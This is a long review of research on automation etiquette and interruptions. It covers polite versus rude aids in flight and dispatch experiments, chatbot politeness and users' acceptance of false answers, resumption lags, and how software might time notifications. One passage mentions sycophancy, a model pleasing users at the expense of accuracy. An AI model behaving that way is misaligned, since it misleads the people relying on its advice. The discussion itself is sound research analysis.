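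Power is harder to settle. An owner can switch a machine off, which suggests a high value for P and a very deferential machine. Mott and colleagues cite research showing that people expect more power over robots than over humans in the same roles. But machines often speak for someone else. A dispenser that relays a doctor's instructions has some of the doctor's authority, and a military aid may have a commander's. It is therefore unclear whose power belongs in the formula, and Miller's model already handled power less well in experiments on directives.

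A machine's status may also affect which kinds of redress it can use. Mott and colleagues suggest that people disliked the robot's indirect replies partly because friendship and fellowship are false coming from a robot. Their best-rated reply counts against this explanation, because it included "I am sorry" and "we", which claim a feeling and membership of the team. People may accept such phrases as formulas when a machine is being formal and object only when it acts like a friend. An experiment could test this by having the robot refuse equally clearly with and without the friendly phrases.

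### Measuring the politeness of language models

A pill dispenser chooses from a few sentences that its designer wrote, but a language model composes its own, so researchers have to study which politeness strategies it chooses. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) gave people and models the same English-language scenarios. Both groups chose from limited options in some tasks and wrote freely in others. The larger models, with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reproduced the main patterns that earlier research had found in people. In the open-ended tasks, human judges preferred the models' replies.

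The models nevertheless relied too heavily on negative politeness. They used hedges and distant phrasing even in positive situations, where people would more naturally offer a compliment or show interest. Zhao and Hawkins warn that this could mislead readers. By Brown and Levinson's logic, people expect redress to match the threat, so a reader who meets many hedges may infer bad news. A student whose essay is excellent could read "you might perhaps consider whether the opening works" and conclude that the opening is weak.

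*Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models* treats polite feedback as a trade-off between giving accurate information and sparing someone's feelings. Miller's balance does not measure how informative the feedback is, so two comments on a bad essay can have equal redress even if only one tells the student what is wrong. Some measures of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, also use the concept of face. To judge a model's advice, a researcher needs to score separately how well the wording protects the reader's face and whether the reader comes away with the right information.

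## Do polite machines make operators perform better?

The experiments had conflicting results. In the best-known one, people diagnosed engine faults better with a well-mannered aid. In two later ones, people were more accurate with a rude machine, and in a fourth they caught more of a chatbot's errors when it was polite. The experimenters also meant different things by etiquette. Some varied the machine's tone of voice or when it interrupted, and others varied the feedback after each answer or the phrases around a fact.

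### The engine-fault experiment

Parasuraman and Miller published the best-known experiment in 2004, in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*. They studied a machine that hardly resembles a person, in a job where a mistake can be disastrous, while other researchers were studying the manners of programs designed to seem like people.

Sixteen people, some of them general aviation pilots and the rest not pilots, took part in a simulated flight. They had to diagnose engine malfunctions using information and advice from an automated aid similar to the alerting systems in modern aircraft. The aid was right in either 80 or 60 per cent of cases, and its etiquette was either good or poor.

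Participants diagnosed faults better with the well-mannered aid and trusted it more. They did nearly as well with a well-mannered aid that was 60 per cent reliable as with an ill-mannered one that was 80 per cent reliable.

In the original study, the well-mannered aid let the operator finish one query before raising another, while the ill-mannered aid cut in to urge the next step when the operator was still busy. De Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009), including Parasuraman, call this contrast "repeated interruptions" in *Could you be a little nicer?*. Guyton calls it polite against rude automation, as do Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. That description is further from the original, because it suggests that one aid said "please" and the other was insolent.

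An interruption takes attention from the task whether or not anyone finds it rude. A pilot who is halfway through comparing two engine temperatures may have to start again. But Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, found that holding messages back helped overloaded users with their main task but reduced their awareness of other tasks. The 2004 experiment is therefore better evidence about when an aid should speak than about how courteous its wording should be.

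The comparison with reliability also needs care, because with only 16 participants two averages can be nearly equal by chance even if the true difference is large. The value of 20 points of reliability depends on the task, since a wrong diagnosis does less harm when the operator can easily check it against the gauges.

Good manners helped people diagnose faults, but they also made trust a poorer guide to how often the aid was right. According to Pak and colleagues, people trusted the well-mannered aid that was right 60 per cent of the time about as much as the ill-mannered one that was right 80 per cent of the time, although the well-mannered aid made twice as many errors.

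Attempts to repeat the effect on trust have had mixed results. Pak and colleagues cite one such attempt, a 2009 study in which Spain and Madhavan examined an aid's etiquette together with its pedigree, meaning its supposed expertise.

### Higher accuracy with a rude machine

De Visser and colleagues had fourteen people monitor a group of unmanned vehicles in a firefighting simulation and send them to rescue locations on request. An automated assistant recommended what to do about each request. The researchers varied its tone of voice (friendly or rude) and its reliability (80 or 60 per cent).

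Participants were more accurate with the rude voice. The experimenters also measured situation awareness by asking questions during the task, and scores fell when the voice was friendly and the assistant was 60 per cent reliable. Perhaps people relaxed with a friendly assistant and noticed less, which would matter most when its advice was often wrong.

De Visser and colleagues called these results preliminary, and the sample was even smaller than the one in the 2004 study. If all 14 people tried both voices, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 of a standard deviation. Like the small same-computer studies of the 1990s, it may therefore exaggerate the effect.

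Guyton's experiment was much larger, with 204 students in the final analysis. In the taxi version, a map showed six customers, six taxis and three buses included only as distractions. Students had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer. They also had to watch a panel that showed a new name every six seconds and press a button when "WARREN" appeared. The battlefield version was the same puzzle, with friendly and enemy units in place of taxis and customers.

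The aid listed possible pairs and the distances between them. Each student completed four blocks of 50 trials. The list was in random order in two blocks and ranked from best to worst in the other two, where a student could choose the top line. The aid's calculations were correct 80 per cent of the time in one block of each kind and 60 per cent in the other.

Guyton varied the etiquette of the message that appeared after each answer. A student given good-etiquette feedback might read "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up" after a correct match, and an apology with some encouragement after a wrong one. The bad-etiquette messages were "correct answer" and "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare". In a pilot test, 13 people rated the good-etiquette messages as much more polite.

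Each student saw only one style of feedback and one version of the task. The differences in accuracy were:

| Change | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sorted list instead of random order | +12.4 |
| 80 instead of 60 per cent reliability | +2.4 |
| Bad instead of good etiquette, taxi task | +4.6 |
| Bad instead of good etiquette, battlefield task | −0.3 |

In the taxi task, students matched 68.9 per cent of pairs correctly with rude feedback and 64.3 per cent with kind feedback. That is about two more correct answers in a block of 50. In the battlefield task, the figures were 65.3 per cent with rude feedback and 65.6 per cent with kind feedback.

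As in the 2004 experiment, manner could matter as much as a 20-point difference in reliability, but this time bad manners helped. Reliability may have mattered little because students could see the map, and those who measured the distances by eye were unaffected when the list was wrong.

### Doubts about the taxi result

Each student had four accuracy scores, one per block, and Guyton appears to have treated these as scores from four different people. The main tests have about 820 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many independent observations there are. A comparison between two groups drawn from 204 students should have about 200.

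This matters because a student who is good at the puzzle in one block will probably be good at it in the next, so four scores from one student carry less information than scores from four students. The taxi comparison gave a test statistic, F, of 7.42, and a value above about 3.9 counts as significant. To allow for repeated scores, one can divide F by 1 + 3r, where r is the typical correlation between two scores from the same student. If r is 0.5, F falls to about 3. Any correlation above roughly 0.3 would make the result non-significant, and one that large seems likely.

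The effect was also small. The gap in the taxi task was a little under 0.3 of a standard deviation, and etiquette explained about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. Guyton had planned the sample to detect an effect that explained more than 25 per cent.

Guyton also reports that rude feedback helped taxi dispatchers notice "WARREN", but most students ignored that part of the job. The average student answered only 10 per cent of the calls. Guyton dropped everyone who scored below 10 per cent, which left 48 of the 204 students, only 25 of whom had done the taxi task. The rude messages may have affected which students kept up with the calls, so those left in the two groups may not have been comparable.

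The thesis concludes that manner matters more when automation does more of the work, because etiquette significantly affected accuracy with the sorted list, which amounts to a recommendation, but not with the unsorted one. However, a significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the effect of etiquette differed between them. The gap between rude and kind feedback was 2.5 points with the sorted list, and the overall averages imply a gap of about 1.7 points with the unsorted one. Scores also varied less with the sorted list, which made a gap of a given size easier to detect.

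If rude feedback does improve accuracy, rudeness may not be the reason. The kinder messages were longer. After an error, the rude ones appeared in red with an exclamation mark, while the kind ones had no colour. Telling students they had cost the company a fare also gave them a reason to care about the answer, and a courteous message could have done the same.

Finally, the feedback on participants' work was either kind or harsh, but the aid's list looked the same to everyone. Guyton suggests that commands given before a response might have a stronger effect than comments made afterwards.

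### A polite chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Pak and colleagues varied the politeness of the advice itself. They gave 196 students at a university and a military academy a quiz of 30 difficult questions, each with four possible answers. 76 students worked alone, 68 had help from a chatbot with a neutral tone, and 52 had help from a polite one. The chatbot was a simulation that displayed prepared answers one word at a time. It was wrong on nine questions, chosen at random for each student, and its wrong answer was always one of the four options.

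One question was who designed Hearst Castle in California. The correct answer named the architect Julia Morgan. The false one described a struggling Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni, whom a commercial chatbot had invented at the researchers' request. To make the polite versions, the researchers asked a chatbot to rewrite each answer with politeness markers, such as "with respect".

Students who worked alone got 39 per cent of the questions right. Those with the neutral chatbot got 68 per cent and those with the polite one 69 per cent, a difference of about a third of a question. The two chatbot groups differed more in how they handled the chatbot's errors.

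Pak and colleagues analysed this using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose two students each accept six of the nine false answers, but one accepts all 21 correct answers and the other only 14. The second student accepts two thirds of the answers whether they are true or false, and so cannot tell them apart. The first is just as easily fooled, but is better at recognising a correct answer.

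Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct answers from false ones, and response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject. The standard measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct answers that a person accepts (the hit rate), and F is the share of false answers they accept (the false alarm rate). The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell correct answers from false ones. A negative c means they lean towards accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

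Pak and colleagues used two related measures, A′ and B″, because their data did not follow a bell curve. A′ measures sensitivity from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and B″ measures caution from −1 (very accepting) to +1 (very cautious). Average A′ was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one, and average B″ was 0.10 and 0.20, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers called the effects modest.

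The published rates make the students look harder to fool than they were. Pak and colleagues give false alarm rates of 0.25 for the neutral chatbot and 0.20 for the polite one, but these fit the quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions, not just of those where the chatbot's answer was false. The polite group's hit rate was 0.62. If these students had accepted 62 per cent of the 21 correct answers, they would have got 13 questions right that way. Even if they had also rejected 80 per cent of the false answers and got all of those questions right, they would have scored about 67 per cent, below the 69 per cent they achieved.

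Dividing by the 21 correct and nine false answers instead gives these estimates:

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 89% |
| False answers accepted | 83% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.17 | −0.82 |

On average, students accepted about seven and a half of the nine false answers from the neutral chatbot and six from the polite one. The difference is more than three quarters of a standard deviation, so "modest" understates it. Quiz scores hardly differed between the groups, because a student who rejected a false answer still had to choose among the other three options, and the polite group also rejected slightly more correct answers.

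By these estimates, politeness improved sensitivity more than the published figures indicate. The effect on bias is less certain because the two measures disagree. Students were more cautious with the polite chatbot as measured by c, but slightly less cautious as measured by B″, recalculated from the same estimates. On both measures, both groups were strongly biased towards accepting what they read.

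The polite answers differed from the neutral ones in more than courtesy. The false polite answers averaged 75 words, against 65 for the neutral versions. The polite answer about Fabbroni said that his role was "largely obscured" and ended by saying that his contribution "warrants polite further inquiry". A careful reader could take these phrases as signs that the claim was doubtful. If other rewritten answers had similar phrases, students may have been responding to hints of uncertainty rather than to courtesy.

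Pak and colleagues checked the wording by asking the chatbot which politeness markers it had used, but do not report asking people how polite the answers seemed. "With respect" in an encyclopaedia entry may have seemed odd, or even like the start of a disagreement. A better test would be to have people rate the answers for both politeness and certainty, then compare versions that differed only in politeness.

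### Possible explanations

Guyton suggests that rudeness made students more alert. Under the Yerkes–Dodson law, performance improves with arousal up to a point, then gets worse. Students who received rude feedback rated their task as more critical (14.9 out of 21 across three questions) than those who received kind feedback (13.1). This difference was larger than that between the battlefield task (14.8) and the taxi task (13.9). Rude messages also changed these ratings more in the taxi task, the only one in which they improved accuracy. Perhaps the battlefield task already seemed so serious that rudeness had little effect.

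But nobody measured the students' arousal directly, and the answers to the three questions agreed poorly with one another. A curve that rises and then falls can also fit any result after the fact, whether performance improves, worsens or stays the same. To test the explanation, an experimenter would have to measure arousal and say in advance which students would benefit from rudeness.

Workload explains the taxi result less well. On average, students reported a higher workload with rude feedback, which could mean that they tried harder. But the increase came in the battlefield task, where accuracy stayed the same. Etiquette had no significant effect on workload in the taxi task, where accuracy improved.

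A more promising explanation is that rude feedback made students doubt themselves and so rely more on the aid. On a scale from 10 to 100, they rated their confidence in managing without the aid at 62.8 after rude feedback and 66.7 after kind feedback. With the sorted list, they rated their use of the aid at 59.8 after rude feedback and 53 after kind feedback. Their overall trust scores were almost the same. The journal version, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, gives a similar explanation.

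A student who always chose the top line of the sorted list would score about 80 per cent in the more reliable block and 60 per cent in the other. The average score with the sorted list was 72 per cent. Relying more on the list would therefore help many students in the more reliable block, but in the other block it would hurt those who could score above 60 per cent on their own.

The chatbot experiment partly fits this pattern. Students relied more on the neutral chatbot, agreeing with it on about 89 per cent of questions, compared with about 82 per cent for the polite one. Pak and colleagues argue that people may take a neutral tone as mildly rude because it does nothing to protect their face. But lower self-confidence does not seem to explain the greater reliance, since students in the two groups rated their knowledge of the topics almost equally, at 2.65 with the neutral chatbot and 2.73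 with the polite one.

Lower reliance also cannot fully explain why students became better at telling true answers from false ones. With the polite chatbot, they accepted false answers less often by about 17 percentage points, and correct answers by about 3. Pak and colleagues suggest that students read the polite answers more attentively. Students did rate the quiz as more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot (4.7 against 3.8), but longer and stranger sentences could also explain that rating.

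Attention would then have to work differently in the firefighting simulation, where people's awareness fell when an unreliable assistant had a friendly voice. Novelty might explain both results. People may expect a chatbot to be neutral and an assistant's voice to be pleasant, and pay closer attention when either one surprises them. Pak and colleagues raise novelty as a possible explanation of their own result, though they doubt that anyone would find two politeness markers very new. If novelty is the cause, the benefit should fade as people get used to the machine, but a single quiz is too short to show this.

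Students' trust ratings did not reflect these changes. They rated their trust in the chatbot at about 6.0 when it was neutral and 5.7 when it was polite, which was not a significant difference. A company that compared the two versions by asking users how much they trusted each would probably have concluded that tone made no difference, even though users accepted fewer false answers from one of them.

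### Matching manner to the person

Politeness may help in some situations and hurt in others, so a machine that adjusts its manner could do better than one that is always polite or always blunt. Yang and Dorneich tested a mathematics tutor that adjusts its manner in *Affect-Aware Adaptive Tutoring Based on Human–Automation Etiquette Strategies* (2018). Participants solved problems under different levels of frustration, and the program changed its etiquette strategy either according to a set of rules or at random. The rules improved motivation, confidence, satisfaction and performance more than random changes.

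Guyton cites this as evidence that good etiquette helps. But Yang and Dorneich compared two ways of changing a tutor's manner, not politeness with rudeness. Their result supports fitting a machine's manner to the occasion. A tutor whose manner changes at random may be confusing, though, and some of the advantage may have come from avoiding that confusion. A comparison with a tutor that never changed its manner would help separate the benefit of fitting the occasion from the benefit of avoiding confusion.

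Adapting to an operator may also mean adapting to their training. Pak and colleagues found no sign that military cadets and civilian students responded differently to the chatbot's politeness. But Miller's group found that polite orders made combat air controllers, unlike students, less likely to comply. Cadets have had less time to absorb the habits of a particular job, and judging a quiz answer differs from following an order. Experiments with students are therefore a weak basis for choosing a machine's manner in a control room or cockpit.

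Guyton nevertheless suggests that neutral or slightly rude feedback could help to train overconfident new operators. Such feedback might make them rely more on an aid that outperforms them, but it could also make them rely on one that performs badly. The students who received rude feedback in the battlefield task also reported more workload without becoming more accurate. An instructor could instead show trainees how often they and the aid had each been right, which would give them a reason to rely on the aid only when it was more accurate than they were.

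## What does an interruption cost?

Interruptions like those of the ill-mannered aid in the 2004 engine-fault experiment can slow people down and cause mistakes, and psychologists have measured both effects.

### Stages of an interruption

Suppose a pilot is working through a checklist when the engine aid chimes and prompts for a fuel reading. The chime is the alert, and answering the prompt is the interrupting task. The pilot may finish the current checklist item first, and researchers call the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task the interruption lag. The resumption lag is the time from the end of that task to the pilot's first action back on the checklist. After resuming, the pilot may still skip or repeat an item.

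*Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) describes how Microsoft's paper clip assistant froze the keyboard when it offered help. This left the user no interruption lag (the time between an alert and the start of the interrupting task) in which to finish a sentence.

People do not always switch tasks when an alert sounds. Latorella (1999), in *Investigating Interruptions*, distinguishes five responses. A pilot may fail to notice the alert, miss its significance, decide to ignore it, switch at once, or fit the new task in at a convenient point.

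### Seconds or minutes?

Articles about office work often say that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. The figure goes back to Gloria Mark, who studies attention at work. She told the polling company Gallup in 2006 that office workers took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to interrupted work, and usually did two other tasks first. The figure therefore measures how long people were away from the original task, and they spent much of that time on other work.

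Another popular figure is that office workers switch tasks every three minutes. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) traces it to a 2004 study by Gonzalez and Mark. The figure measures how often people switch, not how much time they lose.

In laboratory experiments, people take seconds to resume an interrupted task. Altmann and Trafton gave 96 students a game in which they supplied tanks with fuel and ammunition and sent them to attack targets. Ten times in each 20-minute session, the computer replaced the game with a radar display, on which the students classified objects as friendly or hostile for 30 to 45 seconds. When the game returned, they took 3.8 seconds to make their first move, double the usual 1.9 seconds between moves.

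The extra delay adds up to about a minute over 30 interruptions, while the interrupting tasks took at least 15 minutes. A two-second delay would be trivial for an office worker but might not be for a driver, since a car at motorway speed travels more than 50 metres in that time.

### How people recover a suspended goal

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) offers the most widely used explanation of the delay. In this theory, a goal is an intention to do something, such as "check the fuel pump next". Each goal has a level of activation, which is roughly how readily it comes to mind, and people act on whichever goal is most active. Old goals fade gradually, so they compete with the current one for some time.

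Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simple formula for activation over periods of up to a few tens of seconds:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal from memory, and T is the number of seconds since the person formed the goal. The theory assumes that someone who concentrates on a goal can retrieve it about ten times a second. A pilot who concentrates on the fuel pump for 1.5 seconds therefore retrieves the goal 15 times, which gives an activation of 2.5. If the pilot then thinks about something else, activation falls to 1.6 at 10 seconds and 1.0 at 30 seconds.

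Each doubling of the time lowers activation by about 0.35, so a goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Doubling the number of retrievals raises activation by about 0.7, enough to offset a fourfold increase in time. A little rehearsal can therefore preserve a goal through a much longer interruption.

Rehearsal alone may not be enough, because the goals of the interrupting task are more recent and so tend to be more active. According to the theory, people also need a cue, such as a half-completed line on the checklist. A cue works only if the person has linked it to the goal before leaving the task and sees it again on returning.

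The theory predicts that a warning will help, because it gives people time to rehearse and to notice cues. Longer interruptions should make people slower to return to their original task, but each extra second should add less delay than the one before. An interrupting task that leaves no room for rehearsal should do more harm than an easy one.

### Warnings and reminders

Trafton and colleagues tested warnings on 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who played the tank game while thinking aloud. Eight of them saw a pair of eyes flash on the screen eight seconds before each interruption, and the other nine had no warning. Those who were warned prepared to return to the game an average of 13.5 times out of 30, compared with 3.1 for the others. Most of the remarks they made in preparing were about what to do next, such as reducing a tank's load, and fewer were about what they had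 just done.

In the first session, the warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds. By the second, the difference was no longer significant, because the people without warnings had become faster at resuming. The warning also froze the mouse and keyboard for its full eight seconds, so people spent more time waiting than they saved when resuming.

The theory implies that one or two seconds' warning should be enough, but the 2004 experiments cast some doubt on that. All 96 students had a warning of two, four, six or eight seconds. The game stayed visible during the warning for half of them, and the screen went blank for the rest. Seeing the game significantly shortened the resumption lag when the warning lasted eight seconds. The result was borderline at six seconds, and seeing the game made no difference at two or four.

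The students who could see the game did not return faster as the warning got longer. The gap seemed to open because those with a blank screen returned more slowly, perhaps because their minds wandered. It therefore may not show that people need more than four seconds to find a useful cue in a complicated display. The experiments also used a separate group of 24 students for each length of warning, and a comparison across all four groups did not confirm that the benefit of seeing the game depended on the length.

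Other experiments support the claim about cues more directly. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, interrupted people who were solving a puzzle. They resumed faster if they had time to prepare, and more slowly if the experimenters changed the visual cues during the interruption. An aid that rearranges a pilot's display while asking a question could therefore make it harder for the pilot to resume the original task.

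### Length, difficulty and similarity

Monk and colleagues tested the predictions about length by asking students to program a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the computer switched them to another task, following an erratically moving aeroplane with the mouse. In one experiment, with data from 11 students, this lasted between 3 and 58 seconds. A logarithmic curve fitted the average resumption lags closely:

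lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189 × ln(length in seconds)

On this curve, people took about 1.2 seconds to resume after a 3-second interruption and 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. Most of the increase came in the first 15 to 25 seconds of interruption, as the theory predicts.

Errors rose more steeply. About 2 per cent of students' first actions departed from their usual sequence after 3-second interruptions, compared with about 10 per cent after interruptions of 38 or 58 seconds. A fivefold increase in errors could matter a great deal on a checklist, even if an extra half-second is easy to overlook.

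In another experiment, Monk and colleagues gave 36 students interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. During the interruptions, a third of the students looked at a blank screen, a third followed the aeroplane, and a third heard letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before.

| Interruption | Average resumption lag | Increase per extra second of interruption | Wrong first actions |
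|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 s | 11 ms | 2% |
| Following the aeroplane | 1.61 s | 13 ms | 1% |
| Comparing letters | 1.79 s | 39 ms | 6% |

The letter task required people to remember and compare, which left them little capacity to rehearse. But the lag grew a little even with a blank screen, when people were free to rehearse throughout. They may have rehearsed badly or not at all, since nobody had told them to rehearse.

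These results appear to contradict an influential earlier study. *What makes interruptions disruptive?* (Gillie and Broadbent, 1989) concluded that an interruption's length did not matter, but its difficulty and similarity to the main task did. In four experiments with ten people each, participants memorised a shopping list of five or seven items, then moved around a simulated town to collect them. The computer interrupted them partway through half the problems.

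Interrupting people with simple sums did not significantly slow them down, whether the sums lasted 30 seconds or two and three-quarter minutes. People were significantly slower after memorising a list of words for two and three-quarter minutes, and after doing sums in which letters stood for digits, even though these took only 51 seconds on average.

Gillie and Broadbent's evidence on the length of interruptions is weak. People took 2.3 seconds longer per item on problems interrupted by the short set of sums, 2.6 seconds longer with the long set, and 3.4 seconds longer with the word list. Only the last difference was statistically significant, but the three differences are similar, and ten people are too few to show that the sums had no effect. Both sets of sums were long enough for goals to have lost most of their activation. If Monk's curve continued that far, the longer set would add only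 about a third of a second to the resumption lag, which would be hard to detect when each item took around 20 seconds.

Their evidence on similarity is also uncertain, because the word list both resembled the shopping list and demanded attention immediately, while people could pause before starting the sums. In Latorella's flight simulator study of 14 airline pilots, similarity was the only one of five task factors with no significant effect. The evidence that difficulty matters is stronger. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, also found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after longer or more complex interruptions.

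### Airline pilots and air traffic control

Students playing an unfamiliar game may handle interruptions worse than professionals do in their own work, but professionals also make errors when interrupted. Monk and colleagues note that investigators have partly blamed interrupted preflight checklists for several plane crashes.

*Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance* (Latorella, 1998) reports how the simulator pilots handled instructions from air traffic control. As they prepared to descend, the pilots had to tune radios, listen to a 45-second recording about conditions at the airport, and read a status page on a screen. A controller's instruction to enter an approach into the flight computer interrupted either the listening or the reading. The instruction came either as speech over the radio or as text on a screen after a brief sound. Each pilot flew every combination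 of interrupted task and instruction type twice, for 28 runs of each combination.

| Pilot's task | Form of instruction | Delay before starting on it | Errors in the pilot's own procedure | Errors in carrying out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Speech | 12.0 s | 27 | 4 |
| Listening | Text | 23.7 s | 8 | 7 |
| Reading | Speech | 10.2 s | 11 | 12 |
| Reading | Text | 11.0 s | 6 | 3 |

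Pilots made by far the most errors in their own procedure when a controller spoke over the recording. They could not follow two voices at once. A text instruction stayed on the screen, so they could finish listening before they acted on it. Pilots also took about seven seconds less to complete both the procedure and the instruction when the instruction came as text.

The disadvantage of text was that pilots who were listening to the recording took twice as long to start carrying out an instruction after acknowledging it as in any other condition. This delay is harmless if the instruction concerns a landing several minutes away, but dangerous if it tells them to avoid another aircraft.

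Neither the form of the instruction nor the pilot's task significantly affected how long pilots took to resume their own procedure. Measuring only resumption time would therefore have missed the difference between 27 errors and 6.

### Interrupting at a breakpoint

People divide an activity into units, and larger units contain smaller ones. Dealing with an e-mail, for example, includes opening it, scrolling through it and copying some text. A breakpoint is the boundary between two units. Bailey and Konstan (2006) argue that a breakpoint is a good moment to interrupt, because people have released the mental resources they needed for one task and have not yet committed them to the next. In memory-for-goals terms, someone at a breakpoint has no half-finished step to recover.

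Adamczyk and Bailey looked for breakpoints in *If Not Now, When?* (2004) by showing 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asking them to list the large and small units. People agreed on 60 to 80 per cent of the divisions. The researchers chose boundaries with high agreement as the best moments to interrupt, and points inside units with low agreement as the worst.

Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised short films and searched for publications on the web. In some trials a news story filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it before going on. The story appeared at a predicted best moment (such as just after they had corrected a spelling mistake), a predicted worst moment (such as while they were typing a correction) or a random moment.

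Students rated their annoyance 56 per cent higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best. They also rated the program's respect for their task 43 per cent higher at the best moments than at the worst. The wording and type of request were the same, so timing alone could make a program seem more considerate. Annoyance was 43 per cent higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with only 16 students this difference was not statistically significant.

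Timing had no significant effect on how long the students took to complete or resume their tasks. However, the software recorded resumption only to the nearest second, and most of the differences that Monk and colleagues found were smaller than that, so the experiment could not have detected them.

Some of the annoyance may have had little to do with mental units. At the worst moment in the film task, the story covered the picture while the narration continued, and many students turned the sound down to read. The best moments in the film and search tasks came just before the student saved the finished work, when almost nothing was left to resume. A fairer test would compare breakpoints with other moments at the same stage of a task, without hiding anything the person needed to see.

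Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, used software that held notifications until it detected a breakpoint. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications appeared immediately. *A Framework for Intelligent Notification Management in Multitasking Domains* reports that interruptions were more disruptive at some sizes of breakpoint than at others, so the end of a sentence and the end of a letter may not be equally good moments to interrupt.

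## How can a machine choose the moment to interrupt?

Software can save a message for a breakpoint only if it can tell when one is coming. Otherwise it can let the user pick the moment, or keep to agreed times. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, set out four methods. Suppose an operator is flying a drone while several programs look out for threats to it:

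- Immediate: a program that finds something takes over the screen, and the operator has to deal with it before flying on.
- Negotiated: the program announces that it has a message, and the operator decides when to open it.
- Mediated: another program judges when the operator is free, and holds messages until then.
- Scheduled: messages arrive together at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

### Four methods compared

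McFarlane tested the methods on 36 people with a video game in which diplomats jumped from an embassy and the player moved stretcher-bearers to catch them. Each jumper had to bounce in three different places to reach safety. A round lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 jumpers and 80 interruptions. At each interruption, the player had to match a coloured shape by colour or by shape. The matching task covered the game, which kept running.

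Every player tried all four methods. In the negotiated version, a blank matching task flashed up for 0.15 seconds, and players pressed a key when they were ready to start it. The mediated version counted the jumpers on the screen and held back matching tasks while there were many. The scheduled version released the waiting tasks every 25 seconds.

| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving jumpers | Negotiated | Scheduled |
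| Matching accurately | No clear winner | Immediate |
| Matching promptly | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Leaving no matches undone | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Pleasing the player | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

The differences could be large. One player, whose scores McFarlane gives as an example, saved 80 of 118 jumpers over two rounds without interruptions. That player saved 65 with negotiation, 46 with either immediate or mediated interruptions, and 39 with the schedule.

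McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small delays matter, in which case immediate interruption is best. A collision warning, for example, cannot wait for a pilot to press a key.

The schedule may have done badly because players couldn't pause the game. About seven matching tasks built up every 25 seconds, and jumpers kept falling while the player worked through them. Someone writing a document would lose less, because the document wouldn't change during the interruption. The mediator judged workload only by counting jumpers, so its poor performance is weak evidence about mediators that measure workload better.

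Negotiation also requires the user to plan. McFarlane noticed that some players kept track of the hidden jumpers in their heads and fitted single matches into gaps in the game. Others let the matches pile up until the game was quiet, then lost track of the game while they cleared the backlog. Seventeen of the 36 players liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last.

### Weighing delay against disruption

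A mediator needs a rule for deciding when to pass on a message. In 1999 Eric Horvitz published 12 principles for software that takes the initiative. According to *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (Edwards, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), they include timing a service to suit the user's attention and choosing actions by their harms, benefits and uncertainties. By this reasoning, a mediator should interrupt now if waiting would do more harm than it would prevent.

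Suppose that interrupting a writer now would cost 10 units of disruption. The writer will finish a paragraph in three minutes, when an interruption would cost only 3. Each minute of delay costs 2, perhaps because a colleague is waiting for a reply. (The numbers are invented.)

cost of waiting = 3 + (2 × 3) = 9

Waiting wins by 9 to 10. It saves 7 units of disruption and costs 6 in delay.

With such a narrow margin, a little uncertainty can reverse the decision. If the software misjudges the breakpoint and the writer is still in mid-thought after three minutes, the interruption costs the full 10 on top of the 6 for delay. If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, the average cost of waiting is:

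(0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 16) = 10.4

The software should now interrupt at once. Waiting pays only if it identifies the breakpoint correctly more than six times in seven.

The software may also be unsure when the breakpoint will come. If it is equally likely to come after one minute or seven, waiting for it carries a penalty of 5 or 17, an average of 11, so interrupting at once is again better. Better still, the software could wait one minute and then interrupt whether or not the writer has stopped. The penalty is then 5 if the breakpoint has come and 12 if it hasn't, an average of 8.5. The time limit lets the software use an early breakpoint without risking a long delay.

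In practice, designers rarely have such numbers. How much an interruption disrupts the user depends on how busy they are, which most software has to guess from typing, mouse movements or a calendar.

### Reading workload from the brain and heart

Dorneich and colleagues tried to measure workload directly. Their Communications Scheduler was a wearable aid for soldiers on foot, who may receive more radio messages than they can follow. A cap recorded electrical activity in the wearer's brain, a patch recorded the heartbeat, and a computer in a backpack classified workload as high or low. In tests on people moving about, the classifier was right 70 to 95 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 70 per cent would not have justified waiting in the writer's case.

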